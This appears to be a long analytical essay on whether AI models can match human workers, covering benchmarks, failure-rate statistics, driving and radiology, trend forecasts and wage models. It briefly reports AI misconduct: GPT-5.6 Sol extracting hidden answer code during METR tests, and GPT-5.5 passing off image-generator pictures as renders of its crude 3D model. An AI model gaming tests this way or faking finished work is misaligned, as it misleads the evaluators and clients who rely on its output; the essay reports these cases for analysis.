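The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports much higher scores for newer models: 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5. Jack Clark's newsletter, Import AI (2026), dates this update to July 2026 and puts the top score at 16.1 per cent. Some of the improvement may come from better test conditions, since each agent now had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticise its drafts. An employer could provide the same things, so the higher scores are legitimate,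 but they do not show how much the models themselves improved.

### Why the scores disagree

GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals on 84.9 per cent of tasks in one test and on 6.3 per cent of projects in the other. Although both tests use real professional standards and human judges, a reader who saw only one figure would badly misjudge how close machines are to equivalence.

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares these two tests with a third, *APEX-Agents* (2026), from the company Mercor. Investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers devised the tasks in *APEX-Agents*.

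| Test | Main kinds of work | Average human time | Method of grading | Best score, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Research and writing across 44 occupations | 7 hours | Experts compare the machine's work with a person's | 74% |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and corporate law | 2 hours | An AI model checks the work against a list of required facts | 30% |
| Remote Labor Index | Design, video, audio and other multimedia | 29 hours | Evaluators decide whether a client would accept the work | 4% |

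The form of the work is part of the explanation. GDPval mostly calls for text and office documents, which language models handle well, while the Remote Labor Index calls for 3D models and animations. Agents on the Remote Labor Index were also limited to software that would run in the test environment, so they could not use Photoshop.

A task's surroundings also affect how hard it is. In APEX-Agents, the machine has to find the relevant documents among files from unrelated clients and unfinished projects, which may be why scores are low even though the tasks take people only about two hours. Mercor's contributors also revised their tasks to make them harder for AI models, and Brand and Burnham could not tell how much this made the tasks differ from ordinary work.

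The Center for AI Safety found that machines' success on the Remote Labor Index did not fall as the projects' human working time rose. Machines failed at some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, and finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would have taken a person hours. This raises doubts about measures such as the time horizons of the research group METR, which rate a model by the length of the tasks it can complete.

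Grading adds uncertainty too. Two experts judging the same pair of GDPval submissions agreed 71 per cent of the time. Evaluators on the Remote Labor Index agreed 94.4 per cent of the time, but almost every submission then was a failure, and evaluators easily agree on obvious failures such as empty files. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the machines' work became more complex.

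Replacing the human graders with software does not yet work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older AI models. The judge then passed GPT-5.5 on 17.9 per cent of projects, nearly three times the rate given by human graders. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and supply realistic pictures of it. It made good-looking pictures with an image generator instead of producing them from its 3D model, which was crude. A grader has to open the 3D model in the right software to notice. Testing is therefore likely to become slower and more expensive as AI models get better at making work look finished.

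None of these tests uses a random sample of the work people do, so their scores don't measure the share of jobs that machines could take. Brand and Burnham expect that even if machines scored very high, people would spend more of their day delegating and checking, and whole professions would not disappear. Newer models have not closed the gap on every test. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which has 122 public tasks based on long professional workflows, the best system passed 45.9 per cent and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, passed 42.6 per cent.

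### Agents that did the engineering but not the research

All these tests specify in advance what the finished work should be. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues tested AI agents on work where the hardest part is deciding what to do.

Researchers who had written two unpublished papers gave an AI agent each paper's central question but none of its findings, a method they call shadow evaluation. One question concerned the personas language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model differ from the data it learned from. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for its own computation, additional processors for experiments and full access to the web. One of each paper's authors then graded the agent's result as if reviewing it for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

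The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faults on rented processors, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Kirgis and colleagues intervened only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. But the reviewers gave the papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

In the run on the second question, the agent considered six approaches and abandoned all of them within 14 hours, after small experiments that could not settle whether they worked. It had more than 100 hours left but never went back to looking for a solution, and instead wrote a paper arguing that none existed. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called that conclusion "a huge leap". AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same faults during the run, and the agent responded by adding caveats. It finished with 59 per cent of its computing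 budget unused.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated this run with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. This agent used more realistic data but made most of the same mistakes, and it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that a machine had written the submissions, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Some leading members of the team were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself uncontrollably, which they disclosed as a possible source of bias. But the results went against one prediction from within the team. Before the runs, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix, which proved too pessimistic.

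The experiment is also hard to reconcile with the claim that testing a machine at a job in isolation is a category error. Two agents with generous resources and no office politics, legal limits or difficult clients still failed at a central part of a researcher's work, which is good evidence that they were not yet equivalent to researchers. Success would have been weaker evidence of equivalence, because a real job would have included those complications. The failures apply only to agents working alone, since a supervisor who checked on the second day could have told the agent to start again.

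### How many clean trials a rare failure requires

A few hundred tasks are enough to measure common failures, but not rare and serious ones. Patwardhan and colleagues asked experts to rate the GPT-5 submissions that had lost to a person's work. The experts classed about 3 per cent as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a false diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. In many jobs, employers would want such errors to be hundreds of times rarer.

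Suppose that each task has the same independent probability p of a serious failure. The probability of completing n tasks without one is then (1 − p)^n. A tester who wants confidence C that the failure rate is below p needs a clean run so long that a machine with a failure rate of p would produce it with a probability of at most 1 − C:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p). When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the tester needs about

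n ≈ −ln(1 − C) / p

trials. For 95 per cent confidence, −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, which gives the simple rule n ≈ 3/p. Showing that a machine makes fewer than one serious error in 10,000 tasks therefore takes about 30,000 tasks without any. If one error occurs, the number rises to about 47,000.

This is far larger than any test described above. If a machine made no serious errors on GDPval's 220 public tasks, we could conclude only that its serious-error rate was below about one in 73. Experts took over an hour to grade each comparison in GDPval. At an hour each, checking 30,000 pieces of work would take one person about 15 years of full-time work.

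The formula also requires that the test tasks resemble the real ones and that failures are independent, and neither condition is likely to hold exactly. Copies of the same model share the same weaknesses, so one unusual type of invoice could cause errors in every office on the same morning. An update to the model may introduce new faults, in which case the count should start again. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strong here, because 30,000 laboratory trials without a failure put an upper bound on the failure rate only under that laboratory's conditions.

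### Driving

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. The American death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. Three divided by that rate is about 275 million, so a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that it was at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

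Even that would show only that the cars were no worse than people. Kalra and Paddock calculated that the fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 20 per cent reduction in deaths if there was one. They concluded that developers could not prove the cars safe by test driving alone before putting them on sale.

Less serious outcomes are easier to study because they happen more often. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the same rule gives 3.9 million miles. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, has since driven far enough for such comparisons. In a peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* (2025), Kristofer Kusano and colleagues compared the crash rates of Waymo's cars over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025, with those of people driving in the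 same cities. The cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury or worse, and 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections.

Kusano and his co-authors work for Waymo, and their results apply to the cities and road types in which its cars operated. The results also do not settle Kalra and Paddock's question about deaths, because the distance driven is only about a fifth of 275 million miles. At the national rate, human drivers would have been involved in about 0.6 deaths over that distance, so a fleet could easily have had none by chance.

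Waymo's cars covered this distance while carrying passengers on public roads, so the best evidence that they match human drivers came from putting them to work. To that extent the case supports Narayanan and Kapoor. But people still did nearly all the driving in the United States when Kusano and colleagues published their results. Researchers could therefore compare the cars with human drivers before the cars had spread everywhere, and a city without driverless taxis in 2025 could consult evidence from cities that had them.

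### Radiology

Radiology shows what can happen when someone predicts the future of an occupation from a machine's performance on one task. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, would outperform radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

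The first results seemed to support him. Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues at Stanford trained a model to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays, and reported in *CheXNet* (2017) that it did better than the average of four radiologists on 420 test images. The radiologists saw only the images, not the patient histories they would normally have had.

The next year, John Zech and colleagues showed in *PLOS Medicine* how such a result could mislead. They trained models to detect pneumonia and tested them on X-rays from other hospitals. In three of five comparisons, the models did significantly worse on these X-rays than on new images from the hospitals where they had trained. The models could also recognise which hospital an image came from. Since pneumonia was far more common at one hospital than at another, they could score well partly by identifying the hospital instead of the disease.

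Reading images is also only part of a radiologist's job. A study of radiologists at three hospitals in Vancouver found that it took up about 36 per cent of their time. They spent the rest on tasks such as consulting other doctors, supervising scans, carrying out procedures and teaching. A machine that read every image perfectly would still leave most of that work to people.

By 2025 American radiologists were in greater demand than ever, even though US regulators had cleared more than 700 radiology models. Deena Mousa reported that year in the magazine *Works in Progress* that training programmes had offered a record 1,208 positions and that radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48 per cent more than in 2015. *The New York Times* reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group that uses AI extensively, had increased its radiology staff by 55 per cent since 2016.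 Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

Employment figures for radiologists, like those for accounting clerks, are weak evidence of what the machines can do, because regulation, legal liability and a growing number of scans could all keep radiologists employed. To find out how well the software performs, researchers have to compare it with radiologists in a working clinic.

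Kristina Lång and colleagues ran such a test in a Swedish breast-screening programme, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. They randomly assigned 80,033 women to either the normal procedure or one in which software estimated the risk and sent most images to only one radiologist. Their first results, published in *The Lancet Oncology* (2023), showed that using the software reduced the number of readings by 44 per cent without finding fewer cancers. The trial tested functional equivalence in a real workplace before other clinics had to decide whether to adopt the system, but it covered only one task, and a radiologist still looked at every image.

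The trial was slow because some missed cancers become apparent only when a woman falls ill before her next screening. The researchers enrolled the first women in 2021 and in 2026 reported that these cancers were no more common in the group screened with the software. By then the version they had tested was about five years old.

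## Can the date be forecast from a trend?

Tests and workplace trials measure a machine at one moment. To get a date from them, a forecaster has to assume that some trend in the results will continue, and the date depends heavily on which kind of curve they choose. An exponential curve has no end point, a logistic curve levels off, and a hyperbolic curve reaches infinity on a particular date.

### Exponential growth and its ceiling

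Suppose that machines have taken over a number A of today's workplace functions, and that this number doubles every D years. It reaches a threshold L after T years, where

T = D × log₂(L / A)

No point on an exponential curve is special, so the formula gives a date only after someone chooses L. The curve's shape also depends on the scale. The computer scientist Toby Walsh points out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that exponential growth in machine intelligence becomes a straight line if intelligence is measured on a logarithmic scale. The choice of scale matters less for displacement, because economists can count tasks but have no natural unit of intelligence.

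Exponential displacement also has to stop by the time the list of current functions runs out. The simplest curve that slows down in time is the logistic curve, which Pierre-François Verhulst devised in the nineteenth century for populations that run short of resources. If the share starts at 1 per cent and at first nearly doubles each year, then after t years it is

S(t) = K / (1 + (K − 1) × 2^(−t))

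where K is the ceiling in per cent. The table compares a future in which machines never take over more than a fifth of current functions with one in which they eventually take over all of them.

| Years from the start | Share if the ceiling is 20% | Share if the ceiling is 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 3.5% | 3.9% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 7.5% |
| 4 | 9.1% | 13.9% |
| 8 | 18.6% | 72.1% |

After two years the futures differ by 0.4 percentage points, which a small measurement error would hide. The gap is obvious by the fourth year, but an economist would have figures from only one of the two columns. A reading of 9.1 per cent could mean that the ceiling is low, or that a recession has delayed investment for a year. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a similar reason for not fitting a logistic curve to AI progress: with data from only the early part of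 the curve, small differences can produce very different ceilings.

Epidemiologists have faced this problem even though their data are far better than economists' data on displacement. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted a model of infection and lockdown to Spain's daily COVID-19 figures up to 29 March 2020. The model matched those figures well, but they were consistent with both a flattening curve and continued exponential growth. It gave a 26 per cent chance that the existing lockdown would produce a peak at all. The peak came around 18 April, after the government had tightened the lockdown on 30 March.

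The range of possible futures was still very wide when Castro and colleagues repeated the exercise with complete, error-free simulated data, because exponential growth magnifies tiny differences in the model's parameters. They also warned against reading too much into a curve that has begun to bend, since growth may be settling into a slower exponential phase. A study of Zika in Brazil, *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, found that estimates of an outbreak's final size stabilized only once the data extended slightly past the turning point.

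Displacement would unfold over years, so forecasters would have more time to correct a forecast. But they could still give only probabilities for where displacement would level off, and a government that responded to the forecast would change the outcome, as Spain's government may have done.

### Hyperbolic growth and 13 November 2026

A hyperbolic growth curve reaches infinity at a finite date, which can be calculated from the curve. Suppose a population doubles in 50 years, then in 25, then in 12.5, and so on. These intervals add up to 100 years, so the population would double infinitely many times within a century.

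The best-known forecast of this kind appeared in *Science* in 1960. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, began with the ordinary equation for population growth, dN/dt = aN, where N is the number of people and a is the growth rate. If a stays constant, growth is exponential. But they argued that people communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at overcoming hazards and therefore grow faster. If a rises in proportion to N, with c as the constant of proportionality, then

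dN/dt = cN², which gives N = 1 / (c(t₀ − t))

The population becomes infinite at the date t₀. Von Foerster and colleagues fitted a slightly more general version to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. They obtained a t₀ of 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years, and the curve typically differed from the estimates by about 7 per cent. They calculated that Napoleon could have predicted the date to within 30 years, and claimed that they could predict it to within about 10.

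The decimal part of the forecast year falls in mid-November, and von Foerster and his coauthors named Friday 13 November 2026, von Foerster's birthday. They chose the day as a joke, and Time (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really expect the population to become infinite. He wanted to draw attention to how fast it was growing.

That date has passed. The fitted equation gives about 54 billion people for the middle of 2023, when there were about 8 billion. Even in hindsight, researchers disagree about when population diverged from the curve. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) puts the start of the divergence in the 1960s, while *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) says that it became evident in the late 1970s. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that population began to fall behind the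 forecast around 1993.

The dates differ partly because the growth rate fell below what the curve required long before the number of people did. The equation required growth to speed up from about 1.5 per cent a year in 1960 to about 3 per cent in 1993. But growth peaked in the early 1960s, according to the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, cited in UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026). The world already had more people in 1960 than the curve required, and it took three decades of slower growth to erase that lead. As late as 1987, the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published a paper titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

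The forecast failed because population growth stopped speeding up as the population became larger and better connected. Families had fewer children, and the global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. Nothing in the fit indicated that this would happen. The curve had matched nearly two thousand years of population estimates, and the historian Alan MacEachern told reporters that it beat most demographers' forecasts in the 1970s and 1980s.

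*The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) checks for hyperbolic growth by plotting 1/N instead of N, the population. A hyperbola then becomes a straight line that falls to zero on the date of the singularity. In data up to 2023, the plot follows such a line from about 1800 to 2000, pointing to a singularity in 2030, but rises above it after 2000. Yakovenko therefore forecasts a peak of 8.23 billion people around 2030 instead of a singularity, although the United Nations' demographers expect growth to continue into the 2080s. The method makes a departure from the curve easy to see, but only after it has begun.

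Forecasters have also been tempted to extrapolate world output. *A Compact Mathematical Model* fits output from the year 1 to 1973 with an even steeper hyperbola. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy allowed for random shocks and fitted a model to output since 10,000 BCE. The median date at which output became infinite in his model was 2047. Roodman did not take infinity literally either, and recent growth had been slower than his model would predict.

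Saner and Wallach specified exponential growth, so these dates do not apply to a functional singularity. But von Foerster's equation would apply if each improvement in AI made the next one come faster. A forecaster using it would need evidence that this feedback would last, which a good fit to past data cannot provide.

### Horses and tractors

Even if machines improve at a steady, predictable rate, people may start using them suddenly, because they compare the machine with an alternative that hardly changes. Zhao describes this pattern in notes on step changes. While a machine is far behind, the alternative is better in almost every case, so years of progress seem to change nothing. Once the two are close, each small improvement makes the machine the better choice in many more cases.

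Andy Jones, a researcher at Anthropic, made this argument in a 2025 essay called *Horses*. He wrote that engines improved by about 20 per cent a decade for two centuries, and that horses were unaffected for most of that time. Then the great majority of American horses disappeared within a couple of decades. Jones thought something similar had happened to part of his own job, answering new colleagues' questions. He said about 80 per cent of those questions stopped coming to him within six months of Claude becoming able to answer some of them.

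The change is more sudden when the jobs differ less. Suppose the easiest job for an engine becomes worth mechanising at one level of quality, and the hardest at a level R times higher. If quality grows at a continuous rate g, the transition takes ln(R) / g. At 20 per cent growth a decade, it takes about 22 years if R = 1.5 and about 126 years if R = 10.

American farms had about 26 million horses and mules in the late 1910s, 19 million in 1930, fewer than 8 million in 1950 and about 3 million in 1960. Replacing farm horses therefore took some forty years, longer than Jones's account suggests, partly because early tractors could do only some of the horses' work. They were good at ploughing and could drive a threshing machine with a belt, but they were too heavy and clumsy to weed between rows of growing maize or cotton. A farmer who bought one still had to feed horses for the rest of the work,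 so the tractor saved less than its performance at ploughing would suggest. In 1924, International Harvester began selling the Farmall, a tractor light and tall enough to work between the rows.

Farm size mattered because a tractor costs about the same on 50 acres as on 500. If owning one costs $300 a year and saves $2 an acre, it pays only on farms of more than 150 acres. The economic historians Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode, in *Reshaping the Landscape* (2001), showed that this threshold was not fixed, because farmers with tractors could buy or rent more land. The historian Sally Clarke found that many Corn Belt farmers who could have profited from a tractor in the 1920s did not buy one, partly because they were wary of debt. New Deal programmes later made the purchase less risky by steadying prices and extending credit.

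Wages also moved the break-even point. Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri argued in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (2014) that improvements in tractors and changes in farm wages can explain most of the slow spread, without assuming that farmers were reluctant. Clarke disagrees with them about how much hesitation mattered. On either account, someone in 1915 with perfect data on engines could not have named the year when tractors would replace horses, but could have made a good guess at the order in which farms would switch, with large wheat farms early and small cotton farms late.

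Critics of Jones's essay objected that it treats human work as a purely economic matter, when people, unlike horses, can have a say in how society uses a technology. The comparison also leaves out new tasks. Farm horses supplied little except pulling power, and once engines provided it more cheaply, farmers had almost no other use for the horses. People can move to other work, at least while machines cannot do that work as well. Neither objection affects the point about timing, since both concern what happens to workers after a machine matches them at a task.

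### Dates from METR's time horizons

AI forecasters most often cite the trend in time horizons measured by METR. METR records how long skilled people take on a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50 per cent time horizon is the human task time at which the curve predicts that the model has a 50 per cent chance of success.

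The horizon measures task difficulty, and a model may finish a two-hour task in minutes. METR also cautions that an eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can do a day's work in any job. The tasks are self-contained, and software can grade them. The people METR timed knew no more about the tasks in advance than a new employee would.

METR found that an exponential curve fitted the horizons of models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. The doubling time is less certain. METR (2026) estimated in January that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The estimate also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, its figure for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, because older models scored lower on the new set and newer ones higher. According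 to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a correction in March changed that figure to 129 days, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 104 to 158.

The formula T = D × log₂(L / A) turns these numbers into dates. The calculations below start in early April 2026 with an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Its horizon in METR's data file is about 17.4 hours at 50 per cent reliability and 3.1 hours at 80 per cent. The calculations assume a working week of 40 hours, a working month of 167 and a working year of 2,000.

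| Length of task | Reliability | Doubling every 89 days | Every 129 days | Every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week | 50% | July 2026 | September 2026 | November 2026 |
| Week | 80% | March 2027 | July 2027 | March 2028 |
| Month | 50% | January 2027 | June 2027 | January 2028 |
| Month | 80% | September 2027 | April 2028 | May 2029 |
| Year | 50% | December 2027 | September 2028 | December 2029 |
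| Year | 80% | July 2028 | July 2029 | April 2031 |

At the middle rate, requiring 80 per cent reliability instead of 50 delays each date by ten to eleven months. Requiring year-long tasks instead of week-long ones delays the date by two years. These delays are modest for such large changes in the threshold, because a fiftyfold increase in task length takes fewer than six doublings. If the trend continued, a forecaster could be quite wrong about the length of task an employer needs and still miss the date by only a couple of years.

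The starting point is uncertain too. The 95 per cent interval for Mythos Preview's 50 per cent horizon runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. At the middle rate, every date in those rows would be almost a year earlier with a starting horizon of 55 hours than with one of 8.5 hours. METR says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person that long. Some of the human times are also estimates, because when METR introduced the current set, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The first two dates in the top row have already passed, but METR's current tasks cannot show whether any model had reached a horizon of 40 hours by then.

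Cheating adds to the difficulty. During tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in the test environment, in one case extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) reported in June that the result depended heavily on how it treated such attempts. Metavert lists the possible horizons as about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 if METR leaves those runs out, and more than 270 if cheating counts as success. The highest and lowest figures are over four doublings apart, or about 19 months of progress at the middle rate. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

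METR has since turned to other evidence. For its September review of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five tasks chosen for their relevance to AI research, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) set out METR's view in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which adds that measuring these capabilities is becoming more difficult. Forecasters now have few trustworthy recent points from which to extend the time-horizon trend.

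There is also no published trend for the reliability that many employers would want. METR does not report a horizon at 99 per cent reliability because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short. It expects this horizon to grow at a similar rate, but that is an assumption, since nobody has measured it well.

### Whether the trend carries over to real work

In November 2026 the writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart and forecasts based on it greatly overstate the length of real tasks that AI can do. He relied on figures that OpenAI and Google had released about how their own staff use AI.

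OpenAI's figures support him on the level of the horizon. The Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the company's agents complete 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those taking four to eight. If METR's horizon of 17 hours applied to this work, both figures would be well above 50 per cent. The results also vary by type of task, from 79 per cent for monitoring the training of models to 25 per cent for writing the code that runs them for users.

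They show the rate of growth less clearly. In March the agents completed 23 per cent of the two-to-four-hour tasks and 13 per cent of the longer ones. They now do better on the longer tasks than they did on the shorter ones in March, so at this modest level of reliability the feasible length has more than doubled in well under a year. Naam's claim that growth lags far behind the forecasts concerns the change between June and October in the task length at which agents succeed 80 per cent of the time. Both could be true if agents are completing longer tasks some of the time but becoming dependable more slowly. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have changed the tasks they delegate as the models improved. If they now delegate harder ones, the success rates understate the progress.

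Other evidence suggests that progress is speeding up. METR spent several months inside Anthropic studying how much AI helps the company develop AI. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's conclusion that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the speedup. Mowshowitz wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

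This is the feedback in von Foerster's equation, with AI systems in place of people. If it continues, the dates in the table are too late. METR found no bottleneck that would stop it, but Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the published version, so outsiders cannot judge how strong that finding is. The finding also concerns research at one AI company, where the staff build the tools they use. A faster pace there would bring new models sooner without changing how long a hospital or an accounting firm takes to reorganise its work.

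### How the published forecasts have moved

Forecasters who combine such trends with their own judgement have mostly moved their dates earlier, though not steadily. On Metaculus, a website that pools the probabilities its users submit, the forecast date for the "first general AI system" was about fifty years away in 2020. By 2023 it had moved up to the early 2030s. It has hardly changed since, and in July 2026 it was October 2032.

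Metaculus resolves such a question with a list of tests that a single system must pass. It must convince judges that it is human in a two-hour conversation, while they try to expose it as a machine, and assemble a complicated model car from instructions. It must also average 90 per cent on a broad knowledge exam, with no subject below 75 per cent, and solve 90 per cent of a set of programming problems on the first attempt.

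A separate question about "weakly general" AI, with a forecast of August 2028, does not require a robot. The system must score well on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance test, and succeed at a reading puzzle and the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. It must also converse well enough to win a silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a contest last held in 2019. A date based on these requirements can slip because nobody has run the right test on one system. Neither question covers cost, employers or displacement, so a government could not use either date as a forecast of a functional singularity.

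The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has moved its dates in both directions. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, depicted AI taking over AI research in 2027. The scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, already thought a slightly later date more likely, and by November 2025 he was saying "around 2030". In spring 2026, the group moved its estimates earlier.

The scenario's faster-than-exponential curve has already been partly checked. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that it predicted an 80 per cent horizon of about four hours by the end of 2025. The best models then managed about one hour. Mythos Preview reached three hours the following April, so the curve was too optimistic by months rather than years.

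Panels of experts give later dates. AI Impacts' pooled forecast for machines that can do every task was 2061 in its 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round. The wording of these questions changes the answers greatly. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a median of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100. The question resolves when most panel members agree that AGI exists.

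These groups' forecasts now differ by about twenty years, but it is hard to tell whether the groups disagree more than they used to. In the summer of 2022, Metaculus users expected general AI around 2040, about twenty years before AI Impacts' researchers expected machines to do every task. That gap has since narrowed to about ten years. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel did not exist in 2022, and it uses a demanding definition, so its members would give a later date even if they agreed with the other groups about the pace of progress.

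Saner and Wallach's second condition is a growing inability to forecast. The spread of forecast dates is a poor measure of that, because forecasters can agree and all be wrong. A better measure would be to ask the same people the same short-range questions every year and see whether their errors grow. For now there are only single cases. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's estimate for Anthropic is about 2, but the lower end of its interval is 1.3, the top of Greenblatt's range.

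## Would wages, employment or growth give advance warning?

Besides test results and expert surveys, forecasters could look for early warning in the figures that governments already publish on wages, employment, profits and growth. Economists have modelled how advancing automation should affect these figures, but their models differ even on whether wages should rise or fall.

### Wages that rise until most work is automated

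Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built one of the best-known models in their chapter "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth". They treat production as a set of tasks that are poor substitutes for one another, so a shortage of one limits the value of the others. For example, a hospital with too few nurses gains little from a second scanner.

Francois (2019), in *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth"*, explains that automation has two opposing effects on the labour share, the part of total income that goes to people for their work. It lowers the share because people work in fewer parts of the economy, but also raises it because what they still do becomes more expensive relative to everything else. These effects can roughly cancel out for a long time, so the model can reproduce the fairly stable labour share of the industrial era.

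A small example shows what this could mean for wages. The numbers are an illustration chosen for easy arithmetic and do not describe any real country. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. This number measures how easily one input can replace another: above one they are good substitutes, and below one each limits the other. The economy has one unit of labour (L = 1) and ten units of capital (K = 10). Machines do a share β of the tasks and people do the rest. Output Y is then given by

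1/Y = β²/K + (1 − β)²/L

If employers pay what an extra worker would add to output, the wage is

w = (1 − β)²Y²/L²

| Share of tasks automated | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 91% (10/11) or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Wages rise at first because labour is the bottleneck. At 50 per cent automation, each automated task gets 20 units of capital, while each remaining task gets only 2 units of labour, so extra labour is very valuable. At 90 per cent, the figures are 11 and 10, and labour is only slightly scarcer than capital. When machines can do ten elevenths of the tasks, both figures are 11, and a unit of labour is worth as much as a unit of capital. Further automation has no effect because firms no longer gain by using one instead of the other.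 Wages end up where they were before any automation, although the economy produces 11 times as much.

The wage peaks at β = 1 − 1/√(K/L + 1), which is about 70 per cent here. With 100 units of capital, it would peak at 90 per cent, so more capital delays the fall in wages.

Wages would therefore be a poor warning. The wage is about 3.7 at 55 per cent automation, when it still has further to rise, and about 3.7 again at 80 per cent, when workers are about to lose most of their income. Growth would be no better, since output doubles between 50 and 70 per cent automation but rises by only about half between 70 and 90 per cent, when wages fall by three quarters.

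Employment does not change in this example because everyone accepts whatever wage is offered. In a country with a minimum wage or unemployment benefits, some people would lose their jobs instead. Even then, employment might not fall until labour had lost much of its value.

An economist watching the labour share would see trouble while wages still looked reassuring. The share is 87 per cent the first time the wage is 3.7 and 38 per cent the second time, and it keeps falling until labour and capital become interchangeable.

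This advantage depends partly on holding capital fixed. The labour share in the example equals

1 / (1 + (β/(1 − β))² × L/K)

so automation lowers it and investment raises it. If capital grew from 10 units to 29 while automation went from 70 to 80 per cent, the labour share would stay at 65 per cent and the wage would more than double. A steady labour share is therefore weak evidence that automation has stalled, since heavy investment could be hiding it.

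### Why the models disagree

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) describes the same contest as a race between automation and capital accumulation. It defines AGI as AI that can do every task people can do, and assumes that machines automate simpler tasks before more complex ones. If enough harder tasks always remain, wages may rise forever. If human work has a maximum complexity, wages collapse when machines reach it, and they can collapse earlier if automation outpaces capital accumulation.

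Rising wages are thus consistent with both outcomes. What distinguishes them is how much difficult work remains, and wage figures do not measure that.

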